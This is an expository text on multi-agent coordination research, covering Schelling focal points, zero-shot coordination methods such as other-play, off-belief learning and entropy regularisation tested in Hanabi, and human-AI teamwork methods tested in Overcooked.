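In these settings an AI needs some knowledge of the other players, and how much depends on the game. For symmetric zero-sum games, Ge and colleagues show that an AI can approximately secure an equal share of the total reward if all its opponents follow the same policy and change it only slowly. A website that draws opponents at random from many users nearly meets the first condition, because facing them is almost the same as facing several copies of the average user. With four players at a table and 10,000 users, the difference in reward is at most 0.0008, where rewards run from −1 to 1. The AI doesn't have to understand the game, because copying what an opponent did in the previous round is nearly enough to secure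 an equal share.

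## Conventions and the choice among equally good solutions

When a common-payoff game has several equally good solutions, the partners have to settle on the same one. Game theorists call this *equilibrium selection*. People do it with strangers every day, on roads and in conversation. AI researchers have mostly looked for methods that lead separately trained agents to the same solution. In Hanabi, some of these methods now succeed almost perfectly, yet the resulting agents can play badly with people.

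### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling asked 42 people to choose heads or tails, and told them they would win if they matched another person given the same instructions. Thirty-six chose heads. Two people drawn at random from this group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone tossed a coin. Schelling also asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station.

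Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, meaning a solution that stands out as the natural one even though nobody has arranged it. It often stands out for reasons unrelated to the rewards. The reward for heads is the same as for tails, but people usually say heads first. Such cues help less when interests conflict. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* found experimentally that they had little effect on players with conflicting interests who knew only their own payoffs. They helped more when nobody had exact information about payoffs, though still less than in games without conflict.

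*How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* recounts how the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's games in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how a group acts in a recurring situation. Almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Some other regularity would have worked too. All this is *common knowledge*: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

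Driving on the right is a convention in the United States, but eating and sleeping are not conventions even though everyone does them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out. A convention can form without an agreement, as in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising each other anything. Language can hardly have begun with an agreement either, because people would have needed a language to discuss it.

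Agents in self-play acquire conventions much as Hume's rowers do, by adjusting to each other over many repetitions.

### Failing to coordinate and lacking skill

Agents can score low with a stranger because they play badly or because they play well by different conventions. Comparing self-play with cross-play scores distinguishes these cases. The twelve Hanabi programs that averaged 23.97 with their own copies and 2.52 with one another were skilled but incompatible. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports a group of agents that were compatible but weak, scoring 14.96 both with their own copies and across training runs.

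Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turn this comparison into a ratio. For two trained pairs $A$ and $B$, it is the cross-play score divided by the average of the two self-play scores:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{2\,J_{\text{XP}}(\pi_A, \pi_B)}{J_{\text{SP}}(\pi_A) + J_{\text{SP}}(\pi_B)}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the pairs lose nothing by swapping partners, regardless of how well they play. For the twelve Hanabi programs, it averages about 0.1.

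Their signalling game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob then either guesses the number, which earns 1 point if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for 0 points. There are 24 ways to match the numbers one-to-one with the signals, and each makes a perfect code. If Alice and Bob each learned a code with a different partner, Bob's guesses are right a quarter of the time on average and the pair loses half a point per round, however much they practised with those partners.

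Learning during the game would help, since there are 16 rounds and Bob sees the true number after each one. Suppose Alice sticks to her code and Bob declines to guess whenever he sees a new signal. After three different signals he can work out what the fourth means, so the pair can expect about 13 of the 16 possible points.

### The exact problem of zero-shot coordination

Hu and colleagues define *zero-shot coordination* as a problem faced by several designers who each build an agent for the same common-payoff game. The designers may agree beforehand on a learning algorithm, but not on the resulting policies or on names for the game's states, actions and observations. Each designer trains a whole team and keeps one member, and the kept agents then play one game together. The task is to find the algorithm that gives these agents the highest expected reward.

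Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made this definition precise. Let $D$ be a game for two players. Each designer $i$ receives $D_i$, a version of $D$ with the labels shuffled at random, and runs the algorithm $\sigma$ on it. A map $f_i$, also drawn at random from those that fit, translates the resulting policy back into the labels of $D$. If $J$ is the expected shared reward, the value of the algorithm is

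$$U(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{D_1, D_2, f_1, f_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A \sim \sigma(D_1),\; \pi_B \sim \sigma(D_2)}\left[J\big((f_1\pi_A)^1, (f_2\pi_B)^2\big)\right].$$

The shuffling rules out cheap solutions. Without it, two designers could agree that their agents will always take the first action on the list.

The formula uses separate training runs in place of people reasoning separately about the same problem. The definition also assumes that the partner's designer uses the same algorithm, whereas in *ad hoc teamwork* an agent has to work with whatever teammates it gets.

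### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. If they pull the same lever, both get 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels, so a player can recognise the 0.9 lever by its payoff but can't tell the other nine apart.

If both players choose at random among the nine, each lever has a chance of $(1/9)^2$ that both will pull it, and their expected reward is

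$$9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 0.11.$$

If both players pull the odd lever, they get 0.9 every time. If each pulls it with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the expected reward is $0.9p^2 + (1-p)^2/9$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The odd lever would be the better choice even if it paid only 0.12. If all ten levers paid 1, the players could expect only 0.1, so making one lever slightly worse lets them earn nine times as much.

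Self-play never finds this solution, because two copies of an agent can learn to pull the same lever out of the nine and earn a reward of 1. But agents from separate training runs usually pull different levers.

However, the right choice depends on the partner. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to coordinate with self-play agents would choose among the nine levers. With such partners, this choice earns 1/9 on average, while the odd lever earns nothing.

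### From the lever game to other-play

Hu and colleagues generalise the reasoning with *symmetries*. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules, its rewards and what the players see unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways to rearrange the nine equal levers. Applying $\phi$ to a policy $\pi$ gives the same policy under new labels:

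$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

Suppose two designers reach the same policy, but without shared labels. Each can know the other's policy only up to a symmetry, and every symmetry is equally likely. So instead of maximising the reward with an exact copy, each should maximise the average reward over all relabelled copies. This is the *other-play* objective:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

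where $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries. A policy that pulls one particular lever among the nine scores 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of them. The policy that pulls the odd lever scores 0.9, because no symmetry moves that lever.

The formula relabels only one player, although both designers choose labels independently. This makes no difference. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change the reward, so $J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\psi(\pi^1), \psi(\phi(\pi^2)))$ for any symmetry $\psi$. If $\phi$ is equally likely to be any symmetry, so is the combination of $\phi$ and $\psi$. Averaging over both gives

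$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2 \sim \Phi}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\right],$$

which is what the two designers' agents can expect to earn together. Hu and colleagues conclude that other-play is the best algorithm the designers could agree on, provided that only one policy maximises the objective.

In practice, other-play needs only a small change to self-play. In each training game, each agent sees the game through its own random relabelling. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 relabellings, but the card numbers are not interchangeable because a 1 has to be played before a 2.

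Adding other-play raised the average cross-play score of the twelve Hanabi programs from 2.52 to 15.32. In another set, whose programs also had to predict which of their cards they could play, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. One of the other-play programs from this second set did better than the other program tested at the board game club, scoring higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tying on two. The two programs were also trained in different setups, so other-play may not explain the whole difference.

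### Objections to other-play

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. A designer can see that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, but other games have less obvious symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding a game's symmetries is in general as hard as *graph isomorphism*, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes.

Some arbitrary conventions break no symmetry, so other-play can't rule them out. One Hanabi program trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours leaves this convention unchanged.

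A further problem is that several incompatible policies can be optimal under other-play. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other did. Other-play makes both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice in the second round, or both switch. If they don't match, they have no way to decide who should switch, so they choose at random again.

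The "repeat" policy and the "switch" policy each earn 0.5 on average, since the players match in the first round half the time and then gain a point. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose a point instead and average −0.5. Training with other-play produced both policies about equally often, so two agents from separate runs score 0 on average, the same as if they chose at random in both rounds.

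Treutlein and colleagues choose among equally good solutions with a *tie-breaker*. Each designer trains many policies with other-play, scores the resulting games with a neural network whose random weights all the designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. They prove that this method is optimal for the problem as defined, but argue that this result shows the definition is wrong, because agreeing on a random network is as arbitrary as agreeing on which lever to pull, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude.

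They propose that designers should be able to agree on general ideas, such as "repeat what worked", but not on code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave the new definition informal.

People also often coordinate by breaking a symmetry. Heads and tails have interchangeable payoffs, so other-play can do no better than choosing at random, which matches half the time. Schelling's respondents did much better because they shared the words and the habit of saying "heads" first. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their problem leaves out such shared context. An agent that has to play with people loses useful information if it ignores the names of the options.

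### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents arbitrary conventions by controlling how an agent interprets its partner's past actions, and it does not need a list of symmetries. When a partner in Hanabi points out a green card, the colour is *grounded* information, which is true whatever the partner's policy. The inference that the card can be played holds only under a certain convention.

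*Off-belief learning* starts from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random, and derives a new policy $\pi_1$ from it:

1. Player $i$ has seen the private history $\tau^i$ and considers every full history $\tau$ that could lie behind it. The player works out the probability $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ of each, as if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far. A hint from a random player conveys only its literal content.
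2. The player calculates the value of each action $a$ on the assumption that everyone will follow $\pi_1$ from then on:

$$Q(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}}\left[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right],$$

where $s$ is the current state and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the expected reward from the next history $\tau'$ onwards.

3. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

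$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp(Q(a \mid \tau^i)/\eta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(a' \mid \tau^i)/\eta)}.$$

If $\eta$ is small, the player almost always takes the best action.

Hu and colleagues prove that each $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$ by working backwards from the end of the game. The beliefs depend only on $\pi_0$, so they fix the values of the last move. The last move then fixes the values of the move before it, and so on back to the start. In self-play, by contrast, the best way to send a signal depends on how the partner reads it, and vice versa, so many different codes can be stable.

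The effect appears in a small game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can freely switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also earn half a point by declining to guess. Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 with their own partner, but two agents with opposite codes lose 10. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so Alice gives up 5 points to show him the animal and they earn 5.

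The assumption that the future partner is competent matters here. An older approach trains each agent as a best response to a less sophisticated partner, starting with a random one. An Alice trained this way expects Bob to guess at random even if he sees the animal, so she ends the game for 1 point.

Hanabi has too many possible histories for Hu and colleagues to compute exact beliefs, so they train a neural network on games played by $\pi_0$ to predict a player's own cards. At each turn in the agent's training, they draw a possible hand from this network, simulate the agent's action and the partner's reply with that hand, and train the agent on the result.

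The first policy averaged 20.92 when paired with copies of itself and 20.85 when paired with policies from other training runs, which shows how well players can do in Hanabi with almost no conventions. In over 60% of this policy's plays, the player knew both the colour and the number of the card.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$. Second-level agents assume that their partners share useful facts, so they can infer more from a hint. Fourth-level agents scored 24.10 with copies of themselves and 23.76 with agents from other training runs. With Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate people, the score rose from 13.56 at the first level to 16.76 at the fourth. Other-play agents scored only 8.55 with Clone Bot.

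The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. A designer can meet this condition by putting simultaneous moves in a fixed order and hiding the first move from the second player, but the resulting unique policy may be poor. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled one of the ten levers at random. Each of the nine equal levers would then be worth 0.1 and the odd lever only 0.09. The second player would choose at random among the nine, the first player would do the same in response, and they would earn 1/9 on average. Hu and colleagues also say that their agents can't adapt to each other and form a convention during the game, as people often do.

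### Entropy regularisation

Forkel and colleagues found that a simpler method can also stop agents from breaking symmetries. The *entropy* of a policy measures how random it is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a).$$

The entropy of an agent's policy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Many training methods add a small entropy bonus, scaled by a coefficient $\alpha$, so that agents keep trying new actions. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger than usual. Their first example is a common-payoff game with three actions.

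| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, both players learn to choose A or both learn to choose B. Agents from different runs match half the time when paired and average 0, although they could have had 1 by choosing C. With a small bonus, if one agent starts with a slight preference for A, its partner learns to prefer A too, and they reinforce each other. A large bonus keeps both players close to random. With a random partner, A and B are each worth 1/3 on average and C is worth 1, so every run comes to prefer C. In this game, the change to C happened at an $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.2.

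Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold when the policy is a table with a separate entry for each action after each history. If $\alpha$ is above the threshold, training has only one stationary point and converges to it from any start. Symmetries map stationary points to stationary points, so this one must stay the same under every symmetry.

The theorem applies to an idealised training process with exact, infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed a proof for noisy steps of ordinary size, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now state that case as a conjecture.

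A policy above the threshold may be too random to score well, so after training the agents always take their most probable action. This works because, at the resting point, actions with a higher expected reward have a higher probability. The most probable action is therefore the best one to take with a partner who still plays partly at random.

That last condition is also the main weakness. Suppose two players each choose one of three options and earn a payoff only if they choose the same one. Two of the options pay 3 and the third pays 2. With a nearly random partner, the options worth 3 pay more on average, so the trained players choose between those two at random and average 1.5. They would earn 2 every time if both chose the third option. In the lever game, high entropy likewise leads players to choose among the nine equal levers, for an average of 1/9.

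An entropy bonus can also make cooperation look too risky when it requires giving up some reward. In a version of the cat and dog game where showing Bob the animal reduces the reward by 8, Alice could still earn 2 by showing it, but a high-entropy Alice can't rely on Bob to guess correctly, so she ends the game for 1. In Yokai, a cooperative memory card game, the bonus needed to make separate runs agree was so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

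In two-player Hanabi, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the method's cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered its self-play score by only 0.03. With three players, cross-play rose from 3.57 to 24.28. Each two-player training run took over 40 hours on one GPU, compared with over 240 hours for the team's own version of off-belief learning.

The results also depend on other settings, including one that controls how far an agent relies on its own estimates of future reward. When Forkel and colleagues lowered this setting from 0.9 to 0.8 and kept $\alpha$ at 0.05, the cross-play score fell from 24.48 to 16.18, with very large differences between pairs.

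### Agreement between copies and agreement with people

Chirra and colleagues tested agents from this line of work in two-player Hanabi with two kinds of stand-in for people: bots trained on records of human games, and Will-Hanabi, a program that follows a set of conventions that human players use. A lost game counts as zero.

| Training method | With own copy | Across runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
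|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, four levels | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, six levels | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High entropy closed a gap of nearly nine points between training runs, but the agents did no better with the human-trained bots. They scored two points lower than the plain self-play agents, though this may be chance, because the plain agents' average has a standard error of 1.54. The high-entropy agents' standard error is only 0.09, so they all did about equally badly. They had settled on the same way of playing, and it worked poorly with the human-trained bots.

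*Off-Belief Learning* reports the same pattern. Other-play agents scored 21.77 across runs and 8.55 with Clone Bot, while agents trained as best responses to less sophisticated partners scored only 17.17 across runs but 13.03 with Clone Bot. Hu and colleagues took the success of off-belief learning as evidence that progress in zero-shot coordination carries over to people. Both scores did rise together from the first level of their method to the fourth, but across methods, a higher score between runs is a poor guide to the score with human-like partners.

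Cross-play between separate training runs measures whether agents agree, not which convention they agree on. In the extreme case, Treutlein and colleagues' random tie-breaker can make separate runs agree without bringing them any closer to the conventions people use.

Off-belief learning has a plausible advantage here, because it starts from the literal meaning of a hint, which people also understand, and adds a few steps of inference. But the two versions in the table differ by almost five points with the human-trained bots, even though each is almost perfectly consistent across its own runs. The versions differ in both learning algorithm and number of levels, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters. More levels don't always help with human-like partners. In three-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues got their best score with Clone Bot at the second level.

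The proof that off-belief learning has one solution assumes a fixed starting policy and a fixed $\eta$. Two teams that share only the general idea of the method may therefore build agents that play differently, and Treutlein and colleagues wanted the definition of zero-shot coordination to cover this situation.

None of the four methods came close to working with Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Will-Hanabi's conventions are one of many sets that fit the rules of Hanabi equally well, so an agent given only the rules has no basis for preferring that set. Human players can learn such conventions from a written guide or from each other.

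## Training with human data or with simulated partners

An AI can learn people's conventions from records of human play, or it can practise with many simulated partners in the hope that some resemble people. It can also watch its partner during the game and adjust. From 2019 on, researchers argued over whether records of human play are necessary, mostly from experiments in Overcooked.

### Ad hoc teamwork

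The general problem predates this dispute. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to Bowling and McCracken (2005) and credits Stone and colleagues (2010) with the formal definition of *ad hoc teamwork*. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, describe it as designing agents that can work with new teammates without prior coordination. The designer starts with a task description and a list of teammates, perhaps with incomplete information about their types and policies, and must produce a policy for one player. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the designer does not control the teammates, and the teammates are cooperative.

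The main difference between ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination is that designers in ad hoc teamwork don't control how their agent's partners learn, whereas in zero-shot coordination all the designers use the same learning algorithm. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, a driver in zero-shot coordination has to work out what two products of the same algorithm would do, while one in ad hoc teamwork has to find out which side the local drivers keep to. Human partners fit ad hoc teamwork better, because no designer can choose how a person learns. Many later papers use the two terms interchangeably, though.

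The classic approach is *type inference*. The designer lists possible types of teammate, each with its own policy $\pi_k$, and gives each type a starting probability $P(k)$. After the teammate has taken actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(k) \prod_{u=1}^{t} \pi_k(a_u \mid s_u).$$

One classic approach chooses actions that work well with the likely types of teammate. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes a second, used in PLASTIC-Policy, which compares present observations with past ones to find the best action. Both approaches need a set of teammates to start from, and the Overcooked dispute was about where those teammates should come from.

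### Learning from recorded human play

Carroll and colleagues suspected that even a crude model of human play would make an AI a much better partner. For each of their five kitchens, they recorded pairs of people playing together online. After they removed unfinished and very poor games, they had between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. They then proceeded as follows:

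1. They divided the games for each kitchen into two random halves.
2. On each half they trained a model by *behaviour cloning*, in which a neural network learns to predict a person's next action from the state of the game. To make the most of so little data, they described the state by 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion.
3. They used one clone as a training partner and kept the other as a human proxy, a stand-in for a person in tests.
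4. They trained an agent to earn as much as possible with the first clone.

If $\hat{\pi}_H$ is the clone and $J$ the expected shared reward, the last step looks for

$$\pi_{AI} = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \hat{\pi}_H).$$

The agent learns what works with a clone, a model that plays roughly as people do, rather than learning to imitate people itself. Training went best when the agent started in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone.

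In simulation, self-play agents scored far less with the human proxy than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match even a clone that only imitated people. An agent trained with the clone as its partner did clearly better. But having a model of the partner didn't always help. A planning program that chose nearly optimal actions for playing with the clone got stuck in loops when paired with the slightly different human proxy.

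Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of three AI partners. One partner had trained with the clone, another in self-play, and the third through *population-based training*, where several agents practise with one another and modified copies of the best replace the worst. The type of partner had a significant effect on the score ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < 0.01$). Teams with the clone-trained agent scored higher than teams with the self-play agent ($p = 0.01$) or the agent from population-based training ($p < 0.01$), and in some kitchens they also outscored pairs of people.

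The clone-trained agent led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of its rivals in the other two. The clones were poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and Carroll and colleagues think this limited the agent's performance there.

The clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play was also smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people adapted. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always carried soup to the serving counter by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The human proxy could not learn to do this, so the simulation underestimated how well self-play agents work with people. The clone-trained agent could not make use of people's ability to adapt, because its training partner never changed.

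The self-play and clone-trained agents also behaved differently. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partners filled the other one. In Coordination Ring, they usually kept to one direction and collided with people repeatedly until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and tended to adapt to the route a person chose for carrying onions.

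Carroll and colleagues thought the clone probably helped in part because it resembled people, and not only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. They reasoned that population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it had not helped. They accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations, for example by training one agent on many kitchens, might still recover most of the lost performance.

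### Fictitious Co-Play

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found that a wider range of partners could do this. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, uses no human records:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each with a different random seed.
2. Keep three saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half of the final reward, and the finished agent. This makes 96 partners.
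3. Freeze the partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96.

Partners trained from different seeds learn different conventions, so the new agent can't rely on any one of them. The checkpoints add differences in skill. A half-trained agent pursues the same goal as a finished one but makes mistakes and wastes time, much like a beginner, and an untrained one hardly helps at all. Saving checkpoints requires no extra training. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting. Its network has a memory, so it can respond to what a partner has done earlier in the game.

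The earlier checkpoints mattered most. When Strouse and colleagues left them out, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 soups per game with a human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Increasing the pool from 4 self-play agents to 32 raised deliveries with the human proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with varying partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a clone-trained agent ($t = 7.8$) or a self-play agent ($t = 12.3$; both $p < 0.001$). The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used the two cooking pots about equally often, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

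People's preferences were less clear. They favoured the new agent over the clone-trained one only narrowly ($p = 0.047$), and in two kitchens they sometimes preferred other partners.

The comparison also put human data at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them for the training partner. Their study shows that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without human data, and that it can outperform an agent trained with one weak clone, but not what better use of human data could achieve. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining varied partners with humanlike ones.

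### Making the partners more varied

Random seeds alone may produce partners that play in much the same way. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore reward the partners for being different. For a population of $n$ partners, they take the average policy

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi^{(i)}(a \mid s)$$

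and add its entropy $H$ to the reward, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$J(\bar{\pi}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha H(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t))\right].$$

In training, each partner plays with a copy of itself and receives $R - \alpha \log \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$, so it earns more for actions that are rare in the population as a whole. The entropy of the average policy can be split into two parts:

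$$H(\bar{\pi}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\pi^{(i)}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^{(i)} \,\|\, \bar{\pi}\right),$$

where the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much a partner's policy differs from the average. The bonus therefore rises when the partners act more randomly and when they differ more from one another. It can't tell these apart. If one partner always turns left at a corner and another always turns right, the average policy has an entropy of $\log 2$. Two partners who each toss a coin produce the same entropy, though they don't represent two strategies.

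Zhao and colleagues also have the final agent train more often with difficult partners. If it trained with all partners equally often, it could raise its average score by concentrating on the easy ones. They prove a lower bound on the agent's score with a person, provided that at least one partner in the population plays almost as that person does.

Yu, Gao and colleagues compared this entropy method with Fictitious Co-Play in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), using the same pool size and amount of training for both. With human proxies in Counter Circuit, the entropy method scored about 110 points and Fictitious Co-Play about 94. Their scores were nearly the same in Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages.

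Yu and colleagues pointed out a different gap in these populations: every partner is trained to earn the game's reward, but a person may want something else. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, soups can contain three onions or three tomatoes, and the tomatoes are further away. All the Fictitious Co-Play partners learned to cook onion soup, so the final agent did too. If a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

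Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, gives each simulated partner a private reward,

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\phi_k$ records an event such as picking up a tomato and $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight. The partner learns to maximise this private reward while its teammate maximises the real one. Yu and colleagues discard partners that cause nearly the same events as others, add partners from the entropy method, and train the final agent with the resulting pool of 36.

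For any fixed way of playing, some private reward provably makes it part of an equilibrium. This result is weak, because a private reward of zero satisfies it by making every policy equally good. It doesn't show that choosing the private reward's weights at random will produce humanlike partners, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 277.9 in Distant Tomato, while the older methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. With human proxies that knew only onion recipes, it scored about the same as the entropy method. Yu and colleagues then tested 60 people, divided among five kitchens. In the Many Orders kitchen, teams with the new agent averaged 382.5 points, compared with 323.5 for the best alternative, largely because the new agent used a middle pot that the other agents neglected. In Distant Tomato,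 it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained some. However, the method depends on a designer choosing the right events, because no weighting can express a preference about an unlisted event.

### Learning to generate partners

A list of 36 or 96 partners still leaves out ways of playing that fall between theirs. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that covers some of these with a model that generates new partners. The model learns from recorded games between people, between simulated agents, or both.

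It is a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder $q$ compresses a recorded game $\tau$ into a short list of numbers $z$, which may capture a player's style or skill. The decoder $p$ uses $z$ and the player's own history so far to predict the next action. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0:t-1})\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid \tau) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)\right].$$

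The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution yields a plausible player. In each training game, GAMMA draws a new $z$, uses the decoder as the partner, and trains the final agent by reinforcement learning to cooperate with that partner.

This approach can also use a small amount of human data. The model learns from simulated games how a wide variety of players act. Liang and colleagues then run a few human games through the encoder, see which values of $z$ these games produce, and draw most training partners from that region.

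Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of training with people and found human data very effective, especially in a new and more complex kitchen. This contradicted the finding of Strouse and colleagues. GAMMA improved results whether it learned from human or simulated games. The better approach was to combine the two, using simulated partners for variety and human records to select among them.

### Coverage, cost and the price of robustness

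Nobody knows whether a set of simulated partners covers the ways real people play. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee depends on this coverage, which they cannot check. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game may need an unrealistically large population of partners. A generative model can blend the styles in its data, but it isn't trained to produce a style unlike any of them.

Liang and colleagues describe LIPO, a method that tries to make simulated partners more varied by rewarding them for scoring badly with one another, so that they develop incompatible conventions. Some of these partners learn to sabotage the game instead, which later methods try to prevent. Training on human data doesn't ensure variety either. Yu and colleagues found that clones trained on human games covered only a narrow part of what people did.

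In Overcooked, training agents has taken far more time than collecting human data, although the usual complaint is that human data is expensive. Carroll and colleagues used about 18,000 steps of human play per kitchen, or roughly 45 minutes at 400 steps a minute. Fictitious Co-Play needed 33 training runs of a billion steps each, and each run took three to eight days. The balance may be different in tasks where people need years of practice or their records are private.

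Even when the training population includes every kind of partner, preparing for the most difficult one can lower the score with the others. Suppose a driver on a narrow road practises with ten partners, of whom nine keep left and one keeps right, and scores 1 for keeping to the same side as the partner and 0 otherwise. Always keeping left scores 0.9 on average but 0 with the tenth partner. Tossing a coin, the maximin policy, averages 0.5 with every partner, which lowers the score with each of the other nine from 1 to 0.5.

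*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite risk, where an agent improves its average score across a population but loses the ability to work with particular partners. Its method, COLE, tracks which partners an agent fails with and gives them more weight in later training. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred COLE's agent to earlier ones on various measures. COLE may find a better compromise between partners, but no fixed policy can follow both a keep-left and a keep-right convention.

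The problem is worst when the set of possible partners is very large. Suppose an AI has to name the same side of a coin as its partner. If the partner is a person, the AI should say heads, as most of Schelling's respondents did, and it would match about 86% of them. If it must prepare equally for partners who say tails, it can't expect to match more than half. The AI can coordinate because it knows its partner is a person, and training it to be robust to every possible partner discards that knowledge.

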